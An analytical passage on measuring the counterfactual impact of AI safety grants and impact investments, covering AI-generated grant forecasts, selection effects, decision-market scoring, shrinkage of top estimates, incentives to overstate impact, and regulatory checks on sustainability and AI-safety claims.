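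Even for YouTube videos, where much of the data is public, a first estimate could be very wrong. Trazzi could challenge the estimate only because Abramovitch and Chen had published their numbers. Nobody outside a large foundation can correct estimates that it keeps private. The scores also measure attention rather than impact, since they don't show what people did after watching or what they would have watched instead.

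Chen said in April 2026 that Manifund had no more analyses of this kind on the way. That month, *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a public database of projects, where experienced reviewers explain their favourites and other users can comment. It began with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. The database gives new donors several opinions instead of one official estimate, and reviewers can build a record that others can check. Brooks accepts that it could turn into a popularity contest. Reviewers can also favour a project that doesn't need the money.

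### FutureSearch's forecasts

A funder can forecast a grant's observable outcomes instead of estimating its effect on catastrophic risk. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* (2026) used an AI forecaster to predict outcomes for 18 safety proposals if they received none, part or all of the funding they requested. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. FutureSearch employees wrote the case study, and the company sells the forecaster.

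To forecast each proposal's uptake, FutureSearch chose a public action that an outside person or organisation might take by the end of 2028 because of the project's new work. The table shows six of the 18 proposals.

| Project | Outcome | Amount sought | Chance with no grant | Chance with full grant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians outside the US back its campaigns | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 points |
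| GPAI Policy Lab | an outside body uses or cites its method of proving how a model was trained | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 16 points |
| Transluce | two AI companies or safety institutes document its tools in official tests | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 points |
| AI Safety Camp | recognised safety groups or researchers adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 points |
| Timaeus | two outside safety groups or researchers use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 points |
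| Tarbell Center | two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 points |

With p₁ for the chance of the outcome with the grant, p₀ for the chance without it and V for the outcome's value,

expected impact = (p₁ − p₀) × V

The Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, is the most likely of the 18 to succeed without the grant, so a donor could easily fund a success there that would have happened anyway. The GPAI Policy Lab will probably fail even with full funding, but the grant more than doubles its chances of success. The grant changes Timaeus's chances only slightly because, as FutureSearch explains, Timaeus is now part of Resolution, which already has a lot of money.

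The chance without the grant already accounts for other donors stepping in, but the difference between the chances with and without the grant leaves out what those donors would do with the money they save if the grant is made.

A donor also has to consider cost. Transluce and AI Safety Camp both gain 10 points, but Transluce needs 39 times as much money. Early funding often has more effect than later funding. For example, the first $250,000 raises ControlAI's chances by 15 points, and the next $750,000 adds only 16.

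FutureSearch warns that the differences don't show which proposals are best, because the outcomes aren't equally valuable. If two companies documenting Transluce's tools is worth four times as much as 250 parliamentarians backing ControlAI, then Transluce's 10 points are worth more than ControlAI's 31. The differences also depend on where FutureSearch set the target. ControlAI started with 120 to 130 qualifying supporters, so it would probably have reached a target of 140 without the grant and missed a target of 600 even with it. In both cases the difference would have been small, even though the grant would have brought in the same number of supporters.

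FutureSearch also used Claude Code, an ordinary AI agent, to forecast three of the outcomes. With no grant, Claude's forecast for Transluce was a 25% chance, close to FutureSearch's 21%. But its forecasts were 55% for ControlAI, compared with FutureSearch's 39%, and 28% for the GPAI Policy Lab, compared with 11%. Claude's forecast for ControlAI relied on ControlAI's own count of its supporters. Its forecast for the GPAI Policy Lab used favourable evidence that FutureSearch's forecaster had missed, including that the lab's head advises the European Union on its AI law. The gaps on those two projects are as large as many of the effects FutureSearch is trying to estimate. An error about what the money would do remains in the estimated effect, whereas an error that is the same at every funding level cancels out when one forecast is subtracted from another.

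The forecasts resolve at the end of 2028, so nobody can check them yet. FutureSearch is confident in them because its forecaster has beaten other AI agents on thousands of other questions. That record is good evidence that it can predict events, but a grantmaker needs to know how much the grant would change those events.

### Why it is hard to score these forecasts

A forecast of what will happen if a donor gives can be misleading about the grant's impact, because the donor's decision is evidence about the project's quality. Suppose half of all projects are strong and succeed 60% of the time, half are weak and succeed 20% of the time, and money makes no difference to either. A good funder backs 90% of the strong projects and 10% of the weak ones. Then 56% of funded projects succeed, compared with 24% of unfunded ones. A forecaster who gave those two figures would be accurate, but the 32-point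 gap would be a selection effect, caused entirely by which projects the funder chose.

*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by FutureSearch, gives a more dramatic example, in which Claude Opus 5 put the chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion at 62% if the United States paused the training of advanced AI, and 8% if it didn't. The model's reasoning was that Congress would pass a pause only after a severe shock, which would also make a disaster more likely, not that a pause would cause disasters. To keep such inferences out of its forecasts, FutureSearch tells its forecaster to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. FutureSearch thinks this works when one identifiable person decides, supplies the background, acts soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Most grants fit that description, but FutureSearch says it has no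 general solution.

Even with better instructions, we can't check the answer. If a donor gives ControlAI $1 million, we will find out whether it reaches 250 parliamentarians, but not whether it would have done so without the donation. *forecasting the way i think about it* makes a similar objection to forecasts of a policy's effect with "all else equal", because a world in which only the policy changes will never exist.

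We can score the forecast for the funding level that occurs. Over many grants, about 70% of the outcomes that a forecaster rated 70% likely should happen. But a forecaster can pass this test and be completely wrong about the effect of funding. Suppose strong projects succeed 60% of the time and weak ones 40%, with or without a grant. The forecaster believes that a grant raises the chance of success from 30% to 60% for strong projects and from 40% to 70% for weak ones. If the funder backs only the strong projects, 60% of the funded projects and 40% of the unfunded ones succeed. These rates match the forecasts, even though the grants had no effect and the forecaster expected them to add 30 percentage points.

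If a funder predicts that strong projects would succeed 30% of the time without a grant, but the true rate is 60%, random assignment would expose the mistake. Some strong projects would go unfunded, and the funder could see how often they succeed. If the Long-Term Future Fund drew lots among the 10% of applications closest to its threshold, it would have about 44 funded and 44 unfunded projects a year. It would need four years of grants to reach the 174 projects per group required to detect an effect of 15 percentage points.

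Randomness also discourages forecasters from lying to influence the decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers has the better forecast, and who rewards experts for improving the current forecasts. Developer A is currently given a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for B was already right. If the expert pretends that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert is rewarded for improving the forecast for A.

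The remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and divide the expert's score by that chance. If the manager hires A with probability d, the expert expects d × (score / d) from the forecast for A, which equals the score, so the expert gains nothing by changing d. Yiling Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts in such a market if any option might have no chance of being chosen.

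A funder who goes against the forecasts in 5% of 40 decisions will make about two choices that it expects to be worse. It also has to multiply the scores in those cases by 20, so it may owe a forecaster a lot of money. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose rewarding forecasters for predicting something else related to the outcome, such as private information the funder already has. For example, a funder could commission a confidential expert review and pay forecasters according to how well they predict it. The funder could then always choose the option that looks best. But if the reviewer is wrong about what the grant would do, the funder will pay forecasters for predicting that mistake.

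In a computer game, researchers can run the same world twice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee et al., 2026) did this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. In a pilot, the researchers changed a player's form of government or added 500 gold to its treasury, then checked whether AI models had predicted the results. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tested 11 language models in 475 Freeciv worlds and found that the best models at ordinary forecasting were not consistently the best at predicting the effects of an intervention. Although a grant is very different from a move in Freeciv, this finding is a reason not to rely too much on FutureSearch's general track record.

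### Writing down what the evidence would look like

A funder that can't randomise can still learn something from a single grant by using process tracing, a political science method for finding evidence of how one event led to another. Before making the grant, the funder writes down what it would expect to see if the grant mattered and if it didn't. It then updates its opinion as evidence comes in.

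Suppose a team wants money to build a safety test. The funder thinks there is a 40% chance that the grant is decisive, meaning that nobody would have a similar test by the end of next year without it. It writes down these probabilities:

| What the funder might see | Chance if the grant is decisive | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other funder offers the team money within six months | 80% | 40% | 2 |
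| The team starts work only when the grant arrives | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Another team publishes a similar test within the year | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A 40% chance is the same as odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. If the funder sees the first two things, the odds become

0.67 × 2 × 1.5 = 2

Odds of 2 are a probability of 67%. If another team then publishes a similar test, the odds fall to 0.5, a probability of 33%. If nobody does, the funder multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and the probability rises to 75%. The updated probability is an estimate of π in Carter's formula, Δ + πΩ.

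Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. Here they probably aren't, since a team with no other offers has to wait for the grant. If the late start adds almost no information once the funder knows about the lack of offers, its ratio might be 1.1 instead of 1.5, and the 67% falls to 59%. Other funders may also have stayed away because they heard about the grant. If that raises the 40% in the first row to 70%, that row's ratio drops from 2 to 1.1.

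The funder should choose the evidence in advance because almost any success looks like proof afterwards. An AI company might be just as likely to adopt the test if the team would have built it without the grant. In that case, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the adoption should not change the funder's mind about whether the grant mattered.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Even if a funder's estimates are right on average, the grant with the highest estimate will usually have less impact than estimated. A proposal can rank first because it is very good or because the funder has overestimated it, and often both are true. Since the funder chooses the proposals with the highest estimates, it tends to overestimate the grants it makes.

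Suppose the true values of proposals follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ², and the funder's estimates have random errors with variance σ². The best guess at a proposal's true value is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

If the mean is 0, the true values have variance 1 and the errors have variance 4, the fraction is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so an estimate of 4 shrinks to 0.8. The highest of 18 estimates would be about 4 on average, so the funder should expect the top proposal to be worth only a fifth of its estimate. With 100 proposals, the highest estimate would average about 5.6 and the true value behind it about 1.1. A longer list therefore raises the expected value of the top proposal, but also the amount by which its estimate overstates that value.

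Shrinking estimates can change their order only when some are more reliable than others. A familiar kind of project with an estimate of 2 and an error variance of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.33, so it is a better choice than the proposal with an estimate of 4. Averaging several opinions also helps. The average of four independent estimates has an error variance of 1 instead of 4, so an average of 4 shrinks to 2. Four reviewers who have all read the same optimistic application are less useful, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

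The same correction applies to FutureSearch's list. The average difference across the 18 proposals is about 14 points. If half the variance in the differences is noise, the best estimate is about 23 points for ControlAI instead of 31, and about 9 for Timaeus instead of 3.

The bell curve may be the wrong assumption for AI safety, where a few projects may be far more valuable than the rest. If so, exceptionally high estimates are more believable, and the formula can shrink them too much. A funder that expects rare, enormous successes has a reason to investigate its highest estimates further before discounting them.

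Funders can measure part of the noise by asking two people to estimate the impact of the same proposals separately. If their errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the difference between their estimates is twice the error variance of a single estimate. A variance of 8 would imply an error variance of 4, as in the example. If they share a bias, such as too much faith in a famous applicant, it won't show up in the difference, and the true error will be larger than measured.

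## Why impact is overstated and what holds claims in check

A funder that backs the proposals with the highest estimates will usually overestimate its grants, even if everyone involved is honest. The way people pay for impact pushes claims up further:

1. The payer can't observe impact. A donor can count a fellowship's alumni but can't see what they would have done without it.
2. The payer relies on a report instead, and the recipient of the money writes it.
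3. The recipient with the best report gets the next grant.
4. Nobody earns anything by finding that a project made no difference.

A hypothetical fellowship has an 80% chance of winning a $2 million grant if it publishes only its placement rate. It could spend $100,000 on a study comparing its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The study has a 40% chance of finding a clear effect, which would raise the chance of the grant to 90%, and a 60% chance of a weak or unclear result, which would lower it to 50%. The overall chance with the study is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66%, so the fellowship would lose $280,000 in expected funding, in addition to the cost of the study.

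In general, a study pays for itself only if

[qg + (1 − q)b − u] × G > C

where q is the chance of a good result, g and b are the chances of the grant after a good or a bad result, u is the chance without a study, G is the size of the grant and C is the cost of the study.

Funders control u, an applicant's chance of being funded without a study. If they counted missing evidence against applicants and u fell to 55%, a study would raise the chance of funding by 11 points. That is worth $220,000 in expected funding, more than twice what the study costs. This fits Ryan Kidd's guess that AI Safety Camp was short of money when it commissioned its outside assessment, and so had less to lose.

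### Who benefits from a good report

Grantees have the most obvious reason to exaggerate and flatter, because they compete for money. A group with three funders can tell each one that its grant came at the decisive moment, and no funder hears what the group told the other two. Some people resist doing this. Hoogland, for example, gave a modest account of what MATS did for Timaeus.

Grantmakers read reports but also write their own for donors, who judge them by their past picks. If 5% of all projects succeed, a grantmaker who chose 100 of them at random would have a 99% chance of at least one success to report. To learn how much a grant mattered, the grantmaker relies mainly on the grantee, who may want another grant.

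Donors could insist on better evidence, but many give partly for the feeling of having helped. They get that feeling without a study, and a study that finds no effect would take it away.

A reputation for safety helps an AI company hire researchers who worry about the technology. It also reassures business customers and investors, and may persuade regulators to leave the company alone. Few of these people can test the company's claims themselves, and the company can choose which results to publicise, including scores on safety benchmarks that rise as models become more capable. Staff who joined because they care about safety provide some protection, since they may object or leave if the claims are false.

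### Lies, selective reports and honest mistakes

Suppose 40 of a fellowship's 100 alumni work in AI safety. If the fellowship reports 60, it is lying. If 36 of the 40 alumni who answered its survey have safety jobs and it advertises a 90% placement rate without the response rate, the figure is true but selective. If it reports 40 and believes it caused all 40 careers, it has made an honest mistake, because some of those alumni would have worked in AI safety anyway.

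Selective reporting can mislead even when nobody intends it to. A programme with no effect might track ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking impressive by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Staff who then report only the encouraging result may sincerely believe it reflects the programme's impact.

When AI companies announced revisions to their safety frameworks, they left out more of the changes that weakened their commitments. Zhu considers two explanations for the incomplete accounts. One, from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, is that each person in a large organisation sees only part of what is going on, so whoever writes the announcement leaves out changes they didn't know about. That should hide good and bad changes equally. The other explanation is that organisations show outsiders a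 formal structure that differs from what they do, which would make them quieter about bad changes. The companies' omissions fit the second explanation better but don't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

Some of the gaps are hard to explain either way. Companies replaced nine files with altered text under the same version label or web address, and two of these replacements significantly changed a commitment. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven framework revisions, but not for the largest.

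Sincere belief seems to explain much of the overstatement among impact investors. Kaufmann and Botha interviewed 124 of them and ran an experiment with 435 participants. Many assumed that businesses such as solar companies and microfinance lenders were inherently good for society, so they watched the financial results and seldom checked the social ones. Kaufmann told Raconteur that investors tend to think about the risk of having no impact before they invest and then treat the question as settled. They then take a company's growth as a sign that it is doing good.

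Impact Entrepreneur's *Impact Underperformance*, by Michael Brown and Lauren Kaufmann, describes interviews with staff at 135 leading organisations. When asked for an example of a successful deal, 82% of respondents said they had judged it at least partly with impact metrics, but only 24% did so when asked for a disappointing one. The rest mostly talked about poor sales, bad management or a company that had drifted from its mission. One interviewee said that the purpose of impact data had been "to share success".

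In seven years of industry surveys, only 1% to 3% of impact investors said their impact had fallen short of their expectations. They may have set themselves easy targets. But few of them use impact data to look for failure, so they have probably missed much of it.

### Do investors pay more for more impact?

Exaggeration would matter less if the people providing the money rewarded real differences in impact. In *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) tested whether investors do. They asked members of a Dutch investors' association to choose between two funds with the same past returns and risk. One had no effect on the climate, and the other saved a stated amount of carbon dioxide, which the researchers guaranteed by paying for verified emission reductions. Each investor made seven choices at different fees, which showed how much extra they would pay for the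 greener fund on a €1,000 investment. The researchers then invested real money for ten randomly chosen participants.

About half of the 196 investors saw a fund that saved half a ton, and the others saw one that saved five tons. Heeb and colleagues repeated the experiment with a separate group of about 80 investors, varying the fund's past return instead, to check that the method could detect a difference.

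| Advantage over the ordinary fund | Extra fee for the smaller advantage | Extra fee for one ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon saved: 0.5 or 5 tons | €42.49 | €48.78 |
| Past yearly return: 0.5 or 5 percentage points higher | €12.82 | €121.22 |

The difference of about €6 for carbon was not statistically significant. Afterwards, 95% of the investors could repeat the figure exactly, so they hadn't overlooked it. A further 125 wealthy people who specialise in impact investing were just as insensitive to the figure.

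When investors saw two green funds side by side, they paid 28% more for the one that saved ten times as much carbon. But when the researchers cut both funds' savings to a tenth, the amounts people would pay hardly changed. They seemed to want the best fund on the list, even if it saved little carbon. People who felt better about choosing the green fund would pay more for it, but how good they felt didn't depend on how much carbon it saved.

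With only about 100 people in each group, the main experiment could have missed a modest effect. *Financing Climate Protection* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Eller and colleagues, 2026) found a modest effect in a similar experiment with 1,219 German investors, who paid about 20% more for a tenfold increase in impact. That premium still gives a fund manager little reason to increase impact. If investors will pay €45 for the smaller impact, they will pay about €9 more for ten times as much. A manager who has to spend €20 to achieve that increase loses €11.

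Investors could trust the impact figures in these experiments, but elsewhere they have to guess, and they tend to guess high. *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing* (Heeb, Kölbel and Weder, 2025) asked 2,101 German retail investors and 182 academic experts what €10,000 in a typical green fund would achieve over ten years. The median investor thought it would offset 10% of one person's emissions, or about eight tons of carbon dioxide. The median expert said 2%, and the most common answer among experts was zero.

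Most of the investors' explanations were about what the companies in the fund do for the climate, while the experts asked whether buying the fund would change what those companies do. Brest and Born call the first enterprise impact and the second investment impact, and the investors had sincerely confused the two. Learning what the experts thought slightly reduced the average extra fee investors would accept, to 0.47% compared with 0.61% among those who didn't learn it, but most of them still preferred the green fund.

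The investors in the experiment by Colonnelli and colleagues did respond strongly to a figure for impact, perhaps because the figure was in money and they were rating a series of companies, which makes comparison easier. In another experiment, cited by Heeb's team, companies gave part of their profits to charity, and people's willingness to pay rose in proportion to the donation. Donors may therefore pay more attention to a figure such as "$830,000 per researcher added" if they can see what other programmes cost on the same measure.

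### What the finance industry has tried

The Operating Principles for Impact Management are the best-known voluntary standard. Devex reported at their launch in 2019 that the principles left investors to decide which impacts to pursue and how to measure them. Each signatory must document "a credible narrative" about what it contributes to each investment, with evidence where possible.

Impact Principles (2025), the body that runs the standard, reviewed nearly 170 of the signatories' public statements. All of them described a contribution, and 51% said they assessed it before investing. Only 33% monitored it afterwards, and 15% evaluated whether it had worked. The standard doesn't require additionality, partly because it is hard to prove and partly because a strict rule could exclude worthwhile deals. One signatory, the Private Infrastructure Development Group, goes further and turns down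 deals where it thinks additionality is weak.

Signatories also have to hire an independent verifier, usually every two or three years, to check that their procedures match the principles. According to Impact Principles' *Principle 9* (2026), this check is not meant to verify the quality of the procedures, the data or the reported results. An investor whose procedures match the principles could therefore pass even if its money made no difference.

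The verifiers' independence is also in doubt. Consultancies and other specialist firms verify 74% of signatories, and some of these firms also sell advice on managing impact. The rules forbid them from verifying a system they helped to build, but a firm that hopes for more work still has a reason to be lenient. Another 6% of signatories use their own internal audit departments. Verification has at least become routine. BlueMark's *Making the Mark VI* covers 153 verifications of investors' practices that BlueMark carried out.

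Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) offers four voluntary labels for sustainable funds. Its *Sustainability Disclosure Requirements (SDR) regime* reserves the Impact label for funds that aim for a positive, measurable effect chosen in advance. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a fund with this label must measure the investor's own contribution as well as the effect of the companies it owns, so the label comes closer to addressing additionality than the voluntary principles do.

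Even so, a fund might meet these conditions without changing anything. It could buy shares in a solar company from another shareholder, count the panels the company sells, and record six meetings in which it asked managers for reforms they had already planned. The figures would all be true, but whether the fund deserved the label would depend on how strictly the FCA interprets "contribution". RSMR (2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which some of the firms that sell funds were unsure what the labels mean.

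The European Union's main disclosure rule makes financial firms explain how they take sustainability into account. Breitenfellner and Gohm wrote in December 2025 that regulators, under pressure from lobbyists, had avoided making impact investors prove that their funds make a difference. They cite a proposal to divide green products into those with verified additionality and those without it. Firms could still sell both kinds, but could not present unverified products as verified.

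A loose impact label can be worse than no label. Dertwinkel-Kalt's team showed some investors a strict label, which gave the better fund three leaves out of five and the weaker fund one. Others saw a loose label, which gave the same funds five leaves and three. Compared with plain text, the strict label made investors respond more to differences in impact, and the loose label made them respond less.

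The United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon offsetting scheme, required projects to demonstrate additionality. Developers had to show that a project needed the income from carbon credits or faced some other barrier, and that it went beyond common practice. Outside auditors checked the applications. Even so, Breitenfellner and Gohm report that many approved projects would have gone ahead without the credits.

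Suppose investors require a 10% return and a developer privately expects a wind farm to earn 11%. In the application, the developer assumes a lower electricity price, which gives a return of 9% without credits and 10.5% with them, so the project appears to need the credits. An auditor can check the arithmetic but can't know what electricity will cost in ten years.

Regulators have had more success with claims they can check against a firm's records. According to the law firm Linklaters, Britain's anti-greenwashing rule requires every firm the FCA authorises to make sustainability claims that are accurate, clear and fair. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the German fund manager DWS $19 million for misleading investors about how it used environmental and social criteria. DWS settled without admitting or denying the findings. The case concerned DWS's procedures, so the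 regulator didn't have to work out what would have happened to any company without DWS's money.

### Legal risks for AI companies

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them, even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios then reported that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A subpoena is a request for information and doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

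Anthropic took on further duties when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. If a company's registration statement contains a significant falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they generally have to show that the company knew the truth or was reckless. A listed company doesn't have to reveal every safety incident, but it can't leave out facts if the omission would make its other statements misleading.

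These laws work best on specific claims. A court can find out whether a company ran a test it said it had run. It would struggle to judge "our research has made AI safer", because the claim is too vague to disprove and nobody can observe what would have happened without the research. Legal risk may also lead companies to replace the detailed safety targets they used to publish with general assurances that are easier to defend.

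### What might work in AI safety

The cheapest remedy is for funders to treat missing evidence as a bad sign. The alternative, rewarding programmes for reporting failure, can be expensive. In the fellowship example, a funder would have to pay for the study and promise the fellowship about $930,000 if it lost its grant after a weak result, just to make running the study as attractive as staying silent. A smaller payment could still help a team that already suspects its project isn't working. The payment should depend on publishing a study the team announced beforehand, so that the funder rewards the evidence rather than the failure.

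Announcing studies in advance also helps funders when a programme publishes nothing. Normally, a funder can't tell whether the programme found bad results or never looked. If the programme has named its main outcome and a publication date, the funder can ask about the results once that date has passed.

Grantmakers could publish reviews of their own grants, as Open Philanthropy did in 2017. Foundations that don't need to raise money are well placed to start, since they have fewer outsiders to impress. But if they choose which grants to review, readers will mostly see successes. A random sample can miss the best grants when a few account for most of the value. If five grants out of 100 are outstanding, a random 20 will include none of them 32% of the time. A better plan is to review every apparent success and a random sample of the rest, then scale up the sample's results to represent all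 the remaining grants.

An independent evaluator is more convincing if the programme doesn't choose or pay them. Several funders could share the cost and assign evaluators themselves. Kidd objected that outsiders don't understand AI research well enough. If so, a specialist could judge the research while somebody else interviewed employers and other funders about what would have happened without the programme.

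Outside audits of AI companies may have the same weakness as verification in impact investing. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, who could confirm that a safety team exists and follows its procedures without asking whether it has ever changed a decision. The auditors should ask that, and they should also compare each company's current promises with its old ones.

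Publication can make people less frank. A grantmaker who knows that an applicant will read a review may leave out the most useful criticism, especially in a field where the two may later work together. World Economic Forum (2025) describes the same reluctance in business, where managers acknowledged within their companies that they had problems measuring impact but rarely told anyone else. Funders could publish totals, such as "12 of our 40 grants achieved little", and keep the details private. Outsiders would then have to trust the funder's judgement of each grant, unless an independent evaluator could see the details.

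Targets can also distort the work they measure. If funders judged fellowships by how much better their fellows do than narrowly rejected applicants, a fellowship could improve its score by no longer referring those applicants to other programmes. Its own fellows would be no better off, and some good applicants would leave the field. Evaluators can guard against this by recording what help the rejected applicants received and by not tying funding to a single number.

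Small organisations are the least able to afford evidence of their impact. The Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Impact investing could entrench inequality without better monitoring* (2024) warns that small businesses in developing countries may lose investment because they can't collect the data investors want. A $100,000 study would cost more than AI Safety Camp spends in a lean year. If funders expected programmes to spend 2% of their budgets on evaluation, a $10 million programme would have $200,000 for a study of its near misses, while a $100,000 programme would have $2,000, enough to look up what its past applicants are doing now.
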